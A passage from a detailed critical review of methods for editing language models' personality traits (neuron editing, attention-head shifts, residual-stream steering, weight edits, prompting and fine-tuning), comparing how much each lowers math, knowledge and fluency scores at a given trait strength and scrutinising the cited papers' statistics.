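Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap to a trade-off between sparse editing and matching individuals. A simpler explanation is that NPTI used each person's scores on a short questionnaire to set the edit, and DPN-LE did not. Without information about a person, a method can hardly match them, however many neurons it edits.

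### Stronger edits and larger sets

Zheng and colleagues varied γ while keeping the selected neurons fixed. The table gives averages over the five traits.

| γ | DPN-LE trait | DPN-LE fluency | DPN-LE_w trait | DPN-LE_w fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.32 | 9.98 | 7.12 | 10.00 |
| 0.8 | 8.02 | 9.85 | 7.84 | 9.89 |
| 1.0 | 8.59 | 9.33 | 8.33 | 9.63 |
| 1.2 | 8.85 | 8.17 | 8.68 | 8.84 |
| 1.5 | 8.49 | 5.42 | 8.66 | 6.58 |

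Above γ = 1.2, both versions lose fluency quickly and gain no personality effect. The paper credits the weighting with making strong edits more stable, since the weighted version keeps more fluency at 1.5. On these scores, though, the weighting does little that a lower γ would not do. If the weights are spread evenly between 0.75 and 1, the weighted edit is on average an eighth weaker at the same γ, so its results at 0.8 should resemble the unweighted ones at 0.7. The weighted version scores 7.84 and 9.89 at 0.8, and interpolating between the table's rows gives about 7.79 and 9.89 for the unweighted version at 0.7. At 1.5, the weighted version is slightly worse than an unweighted edit of matching strength.

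The second ablation keeps γ at 1.0 and changes how many neurons the unweighted version selects:

| Share of each layer | Trait total | Fluency total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.55 | 9.90 |
| 0.5% | 8.59 | 9.33 |
| 1% | 8.60 | 8.46 |
| 2% | 8.63 | 8.13 |
| 3% | 8.68 | 7.78 |

Zheng and colleagues take this to confirm that a few highly trait-specific neurons work better than a larger, less specific set. But as with NPTI's ablations, fluency might fall simply because the edit gets bigger. More than half of the drop between 0.5% and 3% also comes from one trait, extraversion, whose fluency total falls from 9.20 to 5.16.

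A better test combines the two ablations by comparing a small set of neurons at a higher γ with a larger set at a lower γ.

| Trait | Small set, γ = 1.2 (trait / fluency) | Larger set, γ = 1.0 (trait / fluency) |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.5%: 8.61 / 9.00 | 3%: 8.62 / 9.11 |
| Openness | 0.5%: 8.97 / 5.56 | 1%: 9.12 / 7.03 |
| Neuroticism | 0.5%: 9.85 / 9.10 | 3%: 9.70 / 8.45 |
| Extraversion | 0.5%: 8.07 / 7.61 | 3%: 7.22 / 5.16 |

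The smaller set is better for neuroticism and extraversion, the larger one is better for openness, and the two are nearly tied for conscientiousness. These results don't show a general advantage to editing fewer neurons.

### What happens to ability

Zheng and colleagues tested both versions of DPN-LE on the same benchmarks as NPTI, with γ set to 0.8. Each cell in the table gives the average change in points, first for the high direction and then for the low direction.

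| Benchmark | NPTI | DPN-LE | DPN-LE_w |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −16.00 / −40.79 | −10.31 / −5.14 | −7.08 / −5.93 |
| TriviaQA exact match | −5.12 / −6.46 | −6.24 / −8.18 | −3.98 / −5.86 |
| TriviaQA F1 | −3.61 / −4.34 | −4.35 / −5.26 | −2.88 / −3.80 |
| HotpotQA exact match | +0.48 / −1.46 | −1.60 / −1.38 | −1.04 / −1.04 |
| HotpotQA F1 | −1.04 / −2.81 | −3.00 / −2.74 | −2.05 / −2.27 |

The improvement on math is large, especially in the low direction, but it is relative to the DPN-LE paper's own measurement of NPTI. Deng and colleagues measured losses of 1.0 and 2.6 points for NPTI, which are smaller than the losses for either version of DPN-LE here.

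On TriviaQA, the unweighted version loses more than NPTI in both directions, and the weighted version loses slightly less. The paper says the weighted version substantially outperforms NPTI on this benchmark, but the exact-match differences are 1.1 and 0.6 points. On HotpotQA, the paper compares the weighted version only with NPTI's losses in the low direction, which are larger than its losses in the high direction. In the high direction, NPTI does better on both measures. The HotpotQA changes are all too small to give either method a clear lead.

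The results by trait are much less even than the averages. The trait totals are for the unweighted version at the same γ of 0.8.

| Trait | Trait total | GSM8K, DPN-LE | GSM8K, DPN-LE_w | TriviaQA exact match, DPN-LE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 7.62 | −15.62 / −5.00 | −8.49 / −5.00 | −2.8 / −9.1 |
| Conscientiousness | 7.43 | −5.38 / −1.67 | −6.14 / −1.36 | −1.9 / −8.8 |
| Extraversion | 7.99 | −5.99 / −13.19 | −4.17 / −17.89 | −11.8 / −8.7 |
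| Agreeableness | 7.76 | −5.76 / +1.14 | −5.23 / +0.38 | −1.2 / −8.0 |
| Neuroticism | 9.32 | −18.80 / −6.97 | −11.37 / −5.76 | −13.5 / −6.3 |

Changing only 0.3% of the model's neurons does not keep its ability intact, since it still loses 18.80 points on math and 13.5 on trivia. The weighted variant usually loses less, as expected from a weaker edit. Low extraversion is a clear exception, where the weighted variant loses 17.89 points and the unweighted one loses 13.19. The weights may therefore have some effect besides weakening the edit, or the loss may not rise smoothly with the edit's strength.

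### A weaker edit in the ability tests

At a γ of 0.8, DPN-LE's average trait total is 8.02, about halfway from 6 to 10. NPTI's is 9.43, so the ability tests compare a moderate personality change with a strong one. The one-adjective prompt, at 8.69, also changes personality more than this version of DPN-LE does.

Zheng and colleagues justify choosing 0.8 with their ablation on γ, which they say shows reasonable preservation of capability, but that ablation measured only trait scores and fluency.

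Only three of the ten edits behind the 9.11 (high extraversion, high neuroticism and high openness) used a γ of 0.8. At that strength, they lose an average of 13.5 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on TriviaQA, compared with 19.9 and 6.1 for the same three edits with NPTI. The other seven used a γ of 1.0 to 1.5, and the paper gives no ability scores for them at those strengths.

Neuroticism is another fairly close comparison, because DPN-LE's trait total is already 9.32 at a γ of 0.8, not far below NPTI's 9.92. Averaged over the two directions, DPN-LE loses 12.9 points on GSM8K, compared with 21.3 for NPTI. On TriviaQA, DPN-LE loses 9.9 points and NPTI loses 3.8. So where the two methods are closest in strength, DPN-LE harms math less and factual recall more.

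### Comparing methods at the same trait score

Almost any editing method looks harmless at a low enough strength. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) benchmarked 23 methods and found that, among the adjustable ones, side effects generally grew along with the intended effect. Comparing one method at half strength with another at nearly full strength therefore tends to favor the weaker edit. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), which studied a related kind of steering, acknowledges that it tested only one strength and that the severe losses it found may not occur at lower ones.

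The remedy is to measure a curve for each method:

1. Run the edit at several values of γ for one direction of one trait.
2. At each value, measure the trait score and the benchmark scores of the same edited model.
3. Plot the change in trait score horizontally and the loss of ability vertically.
4. Compare the methods' losses at the same horizontal position.

Step 1 uses a single direction because the trait total mixes the two.

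The published data allow a rough comparison on fluency. At a γ of 0.8, DPN-LE's fluency total is 9.85, almost the same as NPTI's 9.86, but its trait total is 8.02, compared with NPTI's 9.43. Raising γ increases the trait total but lowers fluency, and even the individually tuned version scores below NPTI on both. If the copied scores are right, NPTI is the better method by this measure.

Each method has only one math result, and the results are at different trait scores. If DPN-LE's average GSM8K loss of 7.7 points grew in proportion to the trait change, it would be about 12 points at a trait total of 9.11. If it instead grew as fast as the shortfall in fluency, which rises from 0.15 to 0.92 points, it would be about 47 points. NPTI's average loss in the same lab was 28. Neither assumption is a forecast, but they show that the existing scores aren't enough to determine which method reduces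 math ability more at equal trait strength.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, shows how to choose a strength once a curve has been measured. Raj adds vectors to the residual stream of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to change behaviors such as refusing requests or flattering the user. For each behavior, Raj picks the strength with the largest effect that keeps the estimated loss on three benchmarks within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The estimated loss is the pessimistic end of a confidence interval. Raj then repeats the tests at that strength on new questions.

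On the new questions, 40 of the 55 settings chosen with the 3-point budget passed both the behavior and ability tests, compared with 9 of the 24 chosen with the 1-point budget. Most of the failures at 1 point were on the ability test, although wide confidence intervals may explain some of them.

The 3-point budget applied only to the three benchmarks used to choose the strength. GSM8K was not one of them, and its score fell by an average of 10.24 points at the chosen settings. This figure is rough because the test had only 64 questions and just 14 of the 56 results showed a clear decline. DPN-LE could still have a similar problem, since Zheng and colleagues chose its strength by fluency and trait scores. Someone who needs the edited model to do math has to include math when choosing γ.

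### The high direction now does more harm

NPTI loses more math performance when pushing traits low than when pushing them high, which Zheng and colleagues attributed to inhibition of the model's usual way of expressing itself. Unweighted DPN-LE reverses the order, losing 10.31 points when pushing high and 5.14 when pushing low. The order flips for openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness.

This counts against their explanation. DPN-LE's two directions are opposite edits of exactly the same size, so if inhibition were more harmful to the model, the low direction should still do more damage.

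The low edits were less effective than the high edits at the same γ, which weakens the evidence. For extraversion, setting both directions to a γ of 0.8 gives a trait total of 7.99. Raising only the low direction to 1.2 gives 8.82. Because the high edit is unchanged, the extra 0.83 points must come from the stronger low edit, apart from noise between runs. The same change adds 0.96 points for openness and 0.61 for neuroticism. Low edits needed an average γ of 1.24 for their best scores, while high edits needed 0.92. A γ of 0.8 was therefore further below the best setting for low edits, and at 1.24 their math losses might catch up with those of the high edits.

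Clipping is another possible reason for the reversal, since it may do more harm in NPTI's low direction and DPN-LE doesn't use it. Running NPTI without clipping would show how much of the low-direction loss clipping causes. Clipping probably doesn't explain everything, because on TriviaQA the low direction is still more harmful for both methods.

The reversal also weakens the suggestion that certain traits share mechanisms with reasoning. Editing for low openness lowers the GSM8K math score by 66.03 points with NPTI and 5.00 with DPN-LE. Across all ten edits, the correlation between the two methods' GSM8K losses is only about 0.04, although the same team measured both on the same model. If the trait determined the damage, the losses should correlate more strongly. The methods' different editing strengths may hide some of the correlation, but the way each method edits seems to matter more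 than the trait.

### Whether the number of neurons makes the difference

Even if DPN-LE preserves math ability better at equal trait strength, the smaller number of neurons may not be the reason. DPN-LE also leaves the first 12 layers unedited, changes the full product, and does no clipping. Any of these differences could reduce the loss in math ability.

An experimenter could isolate the effect of the number of neurons edited by building DPN-LE's vector from the top 0.1%, 0.5% and 3% of neurons in each layer, and from the whole layer. They would adjust γ until all four versions had the same trait score, then compare their losses in GSM8K accuracy. If the loss rose with the number of neurons, that would support the case for sparse editing.

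The missing control with random neurons is a separate problem. Raj uses three kinds of control that would suit DPN-LE, because its edit is a fixed vector in each layer:

- **Same length:** random directions scaled to the length of the real vector.
- **Shuffled labels:** vectors made from the same examples, with the two opposite answers swapped at random in about half of the pairs.
- **Same disruption:** random directions scaled until they change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector does.

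In Raj's experiments, the real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points, while all three controls had an average effect close to zero. This shows that the vectors' direction mattered, not just their size. For DPN-LE, the same controls would also need to be tested on GSM8K to show whether the math loss depends on direction too.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how representative the 1,000 pairs of prompts are, that editing a model toward low extraversion or high neuroticism still reduces its math ability considerably, and that they have not tried combining traits. They published the paper in July 2026 in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics venue, and no independent test of DPN-LE seems to have appeared.

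## What other ways of changing personality cost

The neuron-editing methods NPTI and DPN-LE both lower math scores. Prompts and residual-stream edits have also lowered scores, in one case by 45 points. It is harder to tell whether neuron editing reduces capability more than the alternatives do, because most of them were given easier tests or changed personality less.

### Picking a letter and writing out an answer

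Most of the studies below measured ability with MMLU, a set of four-option questions on school and professional subjects. An experimenter can score such a question by checking which answer letter the model assigns the highest probability immediately after the question. This requires only one prediction, whereas a written solution to a math problem may take 200 tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it.

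Suppose an edit gives every token a 0.3% chance of sending the answer off course for good. A one-letter answer then goes wrong 0.3% of the time, but a 200-token answer goes wrong in

1 − 0.997²⁰⁰ = 45%

of cases. The same edit looks harmless on one test and ruinous on the other.

Guessing also makes the damage look smaller. A model that knows the answers to 60% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest scores about 60 + 40/4 = 70%. If an edit reduces the share it knows to 45%, it scores about 45 + 55/4 = 59%. Its score falls by only about 11 points, although the share of answers it knows has fallen by 15.

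The IRIS edit for low openness fits this pattern, lowering the score on GSM8K by 9.5 points and on the multiple-choice CommonsenseQA by 0.1. But in Deng and colleagues' tests, NPTI's high-neuroticism edit lowered the CommonsenseQA score more than the GSM8K score. A multiple-choice test can also be as demanding as a math test if the model has to write out its reasoning before it chooses.

### Attention heads

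*Personality Alignment of Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yang and Zhang, 2024) introduces PAS, which shifts the output of selected attention heads instead of editing MLP neurons. PAS starts from a person's answers to a 120-item questionnaire, rewritten as statements that the model accepts or rejects. For each head, it trains a probe to distinguish "yes" examples from "no" examples. It keeps the heads with the most accurate probes and adds a fixed amount to each one's output along the probe's direction. It then searches for the strength of this shift, between 0 and 10, that best reproduces the person's answers.

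Every positive example ends in "Yes" and every negative one in "No", so a probe could tell them apart just by detecting the last word. That may be one reason PAS matches questionnaires fairly well but barely changes free text, where Deng and colleagues measured an average trait total of only 6.93.

To test reasoning, Zhu and colleagues made LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct imitate two invented people, one extremely conscientious and one the opposite. When the model wrote out its solutions, its score on the GSM8K math test rose from 73.47 to 74.15 with the conscientious persona and fell to 72.75 with the other. Both changes are small, about nine questions out of 1,319, and within sampling error. Zhu and colleagues describe the gain as a significant enhancement of reasoning. They found similar trends on seven other reasoning tests, so chance may not explain all of it.

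PAS is the only alternative here with a GSM8K result, which looks much better than those for neuron editing. IRIS lost 8.4 points with its low-conscientiousness edit. However, PAS changes personality so little that it should do little harm. Zhu and colleagues tested no other trait's effect on reasoning, so it is unknown whether low openness or low extraversion would do as little harm.

### One direction in the residual stream

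ActAdd and persona vectors, a later method by Chen and colleagues, add one vector per trait to the residual stream. DPN-LE's edit does much the same, so this approach and neuron editing are not clearly separate.

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, tested this kind of edit on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. They averaged the residual stream over BIG5-CHAT dialogues high in a trait and subtracted the average over dialogues low in it. They combined the differences from many layers into one direction and added it at two layers, one fixed for each trait and the other whichever responds most to the current prompt.

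The strength, α, was the highest value that kept fluency at 3.5 or more out of 5. A GPT judge then scored the model's answers to interview-style personality questions. The table gives these scores, then the changes in points on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. Changes for the high direction come first.

| Trait | Trait score: high / unedited / low | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
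| Openness | 4.0 / 3.6 / 2.8 | +0.45 / −2.21 | −2 / −6 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.2 / 3.5 / 1.4 | −0.84 / −0.92 | −4 / 0 |
| Extraversion | 4.5 / 2.7 / 1.5 | −1.84 / −0.92 | −6 / −2 |
| Agreeableness | 4.5 / 4.2 / 1.3 | −0.92 / +0.45 | 0 / 0 |
| Neuroticism | 4.0 / 1.6 / 1.0 | −1.84 / 0.00 | +2 / −4 |
| Average | 4.2 / 3.1 / 1.6 | −1.00 / −0.72 | −2.0 / −2.4 |

The average gap of 2.64 between high and low corresponds to a trait total of 8.64. On situational questions like those in PersonalityBench, the gap is about 2.1, which corresponds to a total of about 8.1. This is a moderate effect, and the total is close to the 8.20 that Deng and colleagues measured for ActAdd.

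The tests by Bhandari and colleagues are too small to establish their conclusion that steering preserves the model's reasoning and knowledge. All 11 ARC scores are even whole percentages, such as 84 and 78, although the 500 questions they describe would allow steps of 0.2 points. With 50 questions, every score would be an even percentage, and a 6-point loss would mean three fewer correct answers. Nine of the 11 MMLU scores match a whole number of correct answers out of 218. If the test had 218 questions, a real loss of 3 or 4 points would be hard to detect.

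The ability tests also used an α of 4, while the trait experiments used values from 4 to 12. For any trait that needed more than 4, the scores in the table come from a stronger edit than the one tested for ability. Zheng and colleagues' tests of DPN-LE have the same weakness.

Steering raised agreeableness by only 0.3 points but lowered it by 2.9, because the unedited model was already agreeable. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) finds the same asymmetry across 53 traits in two models. In one of them, the most steerable traits include "hyperbolic", "impolite" and "hallucinating", while steering toward "respectful" or "dependable" slightly reduced those traits. A large trait gain therefore usually means a large departure from the model's trained behavior. Some of these departures may also affect accuracy directly, since "hallucinating" is so easy to steer.

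*Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) intervenes on latent features inside the model instead of adding a single trait vector. The effect on personality levels off as the intervention grows, and it trades off against language modeling, the basic task of predicting text. This is evidence that editing features also reduces capability, but performance at predicting text doesn't show how many math problems the model would get wrong.

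### Edits at every layer, and edits to the weights

An edit doesn't have to be the same size at every token. Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, trained a linear classifier at each layer to recognize whether the model was answering as a neurotic, extraverted or agreeable person. As the model writes each token, the method moves the layer's vector R just far enough for the classifier to give the target trait a chosen probability p:

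change = (ln(p / (1 − p)) − b − w·R) / ‖w‖, along the direction of w

Here w and b are the classifier's learned weights and constant for the target trait. If p is 0.9, the first term is 2.2. If the classifier's current score, w·R + b, is −1 and w has length 2, the vector moves by (2.2 + 1) / 2 = 1.6. If the classifier already predicts the target trait, the vector does not move.

Ju and colleagues compared this with two older methods. MEND trains small networks that turn an example of the desired output into a change in the model's weights. IKE puts examples in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The questions came from PersonalityEdit, a benchmark that Mao and colleagues built for an early study of personality editing. The table shows each method's change in MMLU score, in points, averaged over the three target traits.

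| Model | Unedited | Layer edits | MEND | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B Chat | 46.49 | +0.04 | −6.46 | −4.05 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct | 64.75 | −1.39 | −5.50 | −4.32 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B Base | 63.50 | −0.15 | −3.02 | −2.04 |

If the scores come from the full MMLU test of about 14,000 questions, the standard error of each is 0.4 points, so the MEND and IKE losses are real. The IKE result matters most here because IKE changes only the prompt, and scores still fell by 2 to 4 points. That loss can't come from damaged neurons or weights, but the extra examples may distract the model from the question.

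The small losses for the layer edits may understate the cost in longer answers. The method leaves the model unedited while it reads the question and begins editing at the first token of the answer. If Ju and colleagues scored MMLU by that first letter, the edit affected only one prediction. In a 200-token answer, it would act up to 200 times at every layer, and each edited token would influence the ones after it. A GSM8K test would show whether the model can still reason under those conditions.

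The layer edits were also much better at some personality changes than others. In the trait tests, the prompt asked for one trait while the edit aimed at another, and a classifier judged which trait the answer showed. On the LLaMA 3.1 base model, the layer edits succeeded in 44% of cases on average, compared with 33% for IKE and 30% for MEND, but they turned neurotic answers into agreeable ones only 3% of the time.

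MEND's average is misleading because, on LLaMA 2, it succeeded in 97% and 94% of the cases in which the target was extraversion and in none of the others. A method that made every answer look extraverted to the classifier, whatever the target trait, would get the same scores. When GPT-4 rated the answers instead, MEND and IKE often barely increased the target trait and sometimes reduced it. MEND therefore seems to have lowered ability without reliably changing personality.

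Two other studies had less success with probes or with conflicting prompts. In *The Steerable Self*, adding a vector raised the trait scores of small Llama models by about 25%, but steering with probes was unreliable. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that personality cues in the prompt consistently overrode the steering vectors. Editing every layer at every token may be why Ju and colleagues could overcome such cues, but it made the model about three times slower, at 0.56 minutes per answer instead of 0.19.

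### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering in one experiment

Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, compared prompting, LoRA fine-tuning and steering on the same tests. The prompts show the model examples of all five traits and then ask it to adopt one. Steering adds a vector at one layer, calculated from the difference between high-trait and low-trait answers. They tried all three methods on Gemma-2-2B-IT, which has about 2 billion parameters, but only prompting and fine-tuning on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. All the edits push a trait toward its high end.

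A classifier measured the trait gain on a scale from 0 to 1. The ability tests were 350 MMLU questions and 53 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants. The models wrote out their reasoning, and GPT-4.1 Mini picked out the final answers. Each cell in the next table gives the trait gain, followed by the change in MMLU score, in points.

| Trait | Gemma, prompt | Gemma, LoRA | Gemma, steering | LLaMA, prompt | LLaMA, LoRA |
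|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.24 / −7 | 0.21 / −9 | 0.10 / −3 | 0.17 / −2 | 0.06 / −2 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.81 / −7 | 0.78 / +1 | 0.29 / −43 | 0.83 / −4 | 0.84 / +1 |
| Extraversion | 0.91 / −6 | 0.78 / 0 | 0.64 / −14 | 0.94 / −1 | 0.90 / −1 |
| Agreeableness | 0.50 / −7 | 0.97 / −13 | 0.44 / −45 | 0.32 / −1 | 0.95 / −3 |
| Neuroticism | 0.97 / −8 | 0.95 / −15 | 0.50 / −25 | 0.99 / 0 | 1.00 / −1 |
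| Average | 0.69 / −7.0 | 0.74 / −7.2 | 0.39 / −26.0 | 0.65 / −1.6 | 0.75 / −1.2 |

In Handa and colleagues' tests on Gemma, steering lowered MMLU scores more than three times as much as fine-tuning did, and it changed personality about half as much. Steering would probably do even worse if both methods changed personality equally. These results don't support the paper's description of fine-tuning as the method that loses the most ability and steering as a middle way.

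The steering may have been too strong. The group chose each vector's layer and strength by how well they induced the trait, and set no limit on the loss of ability. Bhandari and colleagues required a minimum fluency and found no losses this large. The result shows that a residual-stream edit can do as much harm as a neuron edit, but it doesn't show that such harm is unavoidable.

A fall of 45 points is also too large to be only a loss of knowledge. A model that guessed among four options would still get about 25%, so for lost knowledge to explain the whole fall, the unedited model would have had to score at least 70%, which is unlikely for a model this small. Many of the steered model's replies probably contained no usable answer. A test of written reasoning can reveal this kind of failure, which a test of the first letter can miss.

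The results on GAIA and on BBQ, a test of social bias, are harder to interpret. The group used BBQ questions whose text doesn't give enough information to answer them, so the right answer is "unknown". The bias score is positive if the model's answers follow stereotypes and negative if they go against them. Each cell gives the change on GAIA in points, followed by the change in the bias score.

| Trait | Gemma, prompt | Gemma, LoRA | Gemma, steering | LLaMA, prompt | LLaMA, LoRA |
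|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +8 / +1.9 | −4 / +22.3 | −8 / −1.9 | 0 / +13.1 | +4 / +6.3 |
| Conscientiousness | +8 / −1.1 | −6 / −12.4 | −4 / +22.1 | 0 / +10.3 | +2 / +8.3 |
| Extraversion | +8 / −2.7 | −4 / −9.4 | −6 / +5.1 | −2 / +3.8 | +2 / +4.7 |
| Agreeableness | +9 / −0.3 | −8 / −6.0 | −6 / −29.7 | −4 / −2.4 | 0 / +16.4 |
| Neuroticism | +6 / +7.3 | −6 / −14.3 | −13 / −29.7 | −6 / −0.9 | +2 / +8.8 |

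One GAIA question is worth 1.9 points, so most of these changes amount to one to five questions and the largest to seven, which is too few to rank the methods.

The BBQ changes are larger, but a negative change is not always an improvement. Steering Gemma toward agreeableness and steering it toward neuroticism each changed the bias score by −29.7, possibly because the unedited model scored 29.7 and both steered models scored zero. A model with no bias would score zero, but so might one that gave no usable answers. The MMLU losses make the second explanation plausible.

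Handa and colleagues ran each test once. For two independent MMLU scores near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 7 points. None of the LLaMA changes exceeds that. The five losses from prompting Gemma are all between 6 and 8 points, and they share a baseline run, so a baseline score that was high by chance could explain much of them. The large steering losses are much larger than the margin. *Personality Manipulation as a Cognitive Probe in Large Language Models* appears to be the same study under another title rather than a replication.

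In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), prompts with examples produced larger trait gains than either vector steering or fine-tuning, which suggests that prompting is hard for any editing method to match. But *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) found that prompting a model to be less conscientious lowered its scores for MMLU, truthfulness and ethics. Making a model act careless may therefore reduce its ability even without editing its internals.

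### Whether one trait can change without the others

The benchmarks above measure side effects on tasks, but an edit meant to change one personality trait can also change others. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) steered one trait at a time and had GPT-4o-mini score all five. They then repeated the experiment after making the five trait directions perpendicular to one another.

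The simplest way to make two directions perpendicular is to subtract from one its component along the other. If the directions for openness and agreeableness both have length 1 and the cosine between them is 0.6, subtracting 0.6 times the agreeableness direction from the openness direction leaves a vector perpendicular to agreeableness, with length √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8. The result depends on which direction the editor adjusts first. The strictest version in the study avoids this by adjusting all five directions together. In the example, this would turn each direction 18 degrees away from the other.

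The table shows the results for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. Each number is the judge's score under high steering minus its score under low steering.

| Trait steered | Original: that trait | Original: largest effect on another | Perpendicular: that trait | Perpendicular: largest effect on another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5, neuroticism | 2.9 | −3.0, neuroticism |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9, neuroticism | 2.9 | +2.6, agreeableness |
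| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1, neuroticism | 3.0 | −2.5, neuroticism |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | +2.8, conscientiousness | 3.7 | −3.1, neuroticism |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1, agreeableness | 3.2 | −3.1, agreeableness |

With the original directions, the largest side effect averaged 3.08 points, the same as the intended effect. Making the directions perpendicular reduced this average only to 2.86. On Ministral-8B, the side effects fell from 2.62 to 2.24, and steering neuroticism changed extraversion more than neuroticism. These averages somewhat overstate the side effects because they use only the most affected of the four other traits.

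Steering the model toward high openness also made it more agreeable, conscientious and extraverted, and less neurotic. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that steering moves the model along a broader social axis. If so, an edit for "openness" may be largely an edit for pleasantness. The judge could also create some of the overlap, because a warm, curious answer tends to sound calm even if the model's anxiety hasn't changed. If people scored each trait separately, without knowing about the edit, their scores would help to separate these two explanations.

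Perpendicular directions don't guarantee separate behavior, because later layers can turn unrelated changes in the residual stream into similar wording. An earlier result from the same lab also suggests that the trait directions overlap a lot and would be hard to separate. Three dimensions captured 96% of the variation among LLaMA's five trait directions, compared with the 60% to 75% they would capture if the directions were unrelated.

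Separating the directions also seemed to reduce fluency. Average fluency for extraversion fell from 4.9 to 3.8 in the high direction and from 4.3 to 3.6 in the low direction, even though the adjustment was gentler. The study attributes such losses to removing components that the directions share and that the model needs to write well.

The cause of the lower fluency is less clear for openness. The fluency figures for the original directions come from the lab's earlier paper, where the gap between high and low openness was 1.2 points. The gap was 3.1 in the new study, so stronger steering could explain the lower fluency. For extraversion, the gap was 3.0 in both papers, which makes the fluency comparison more convincing. The new study didn't test math or knowledge, so it can't show whether separating the directions harms abilities other than fluency.

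Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, report that simply combining trait vectors to set several traits at once fails because the vectors interfere with each other. They propose making the vectors perpendicular in sequence. This may give better control over a combination, but Bhandari and colleagues' results are a reason to check fluency and every trait after each change.

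### The losses side by side

The table lists the alternatives that have ability scores. The trait gains use three scales, so only gains on the same scale are comparable. For the methods Ju and colleagues tested, the figures are for LLaMA 3.1 8B Base.

| Method and study | What it changes | Test | Average change, points | Trait gain | Was the gain matched to the ability test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
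| PAS, Zhu and colleagues | attention heads | GSM8K, worked answers | +0.7 high, −0.7 low (conscientiousness only) | trait total 6.93 | no, Deng and colleagues measured it separately |
| Trait vector, Bhandari and colleagues | residual stream, two layers | MMLU and ARC, multiple choice | −0.9 and −2.2 | trait total 8.64 | no, the ability test often used a weaker edit |
| Layer edits, Ju and colleagues | residual stream, every layer | MMLU, multiple choice | −0.2 | 44% success | not across methods |
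| MEND, Ju and colleagues | weights | MMLU, multiple choice | −3.0 | 30% success | not across methods |
| IKE, Ju and colleagues | prompt | MMLU, multiple choice | −2.0 | 33% success | not across methods |
| Prompting, Handa and colleagues | prompt | MMLU, multiple choice with reasoning | −7.0 Gemma, −1.6 LLaMA | 0.69 and 0.65 of 1 | roughly, with LoRA |
| LoRA, Handa and colleagues | added weights | MMLU, multiple choice with reasoning | −7.2 Gemma, −1.2 LLaMA | 0.74 and 0.75 of 1 | roughly, with prompting |
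| Steering, Handa and colleagues | residual stream, one layer | MMLU, multiple choice with reasoning | −26.0 Gemma | 0.39 of 1 | no, the gain was much smaller |
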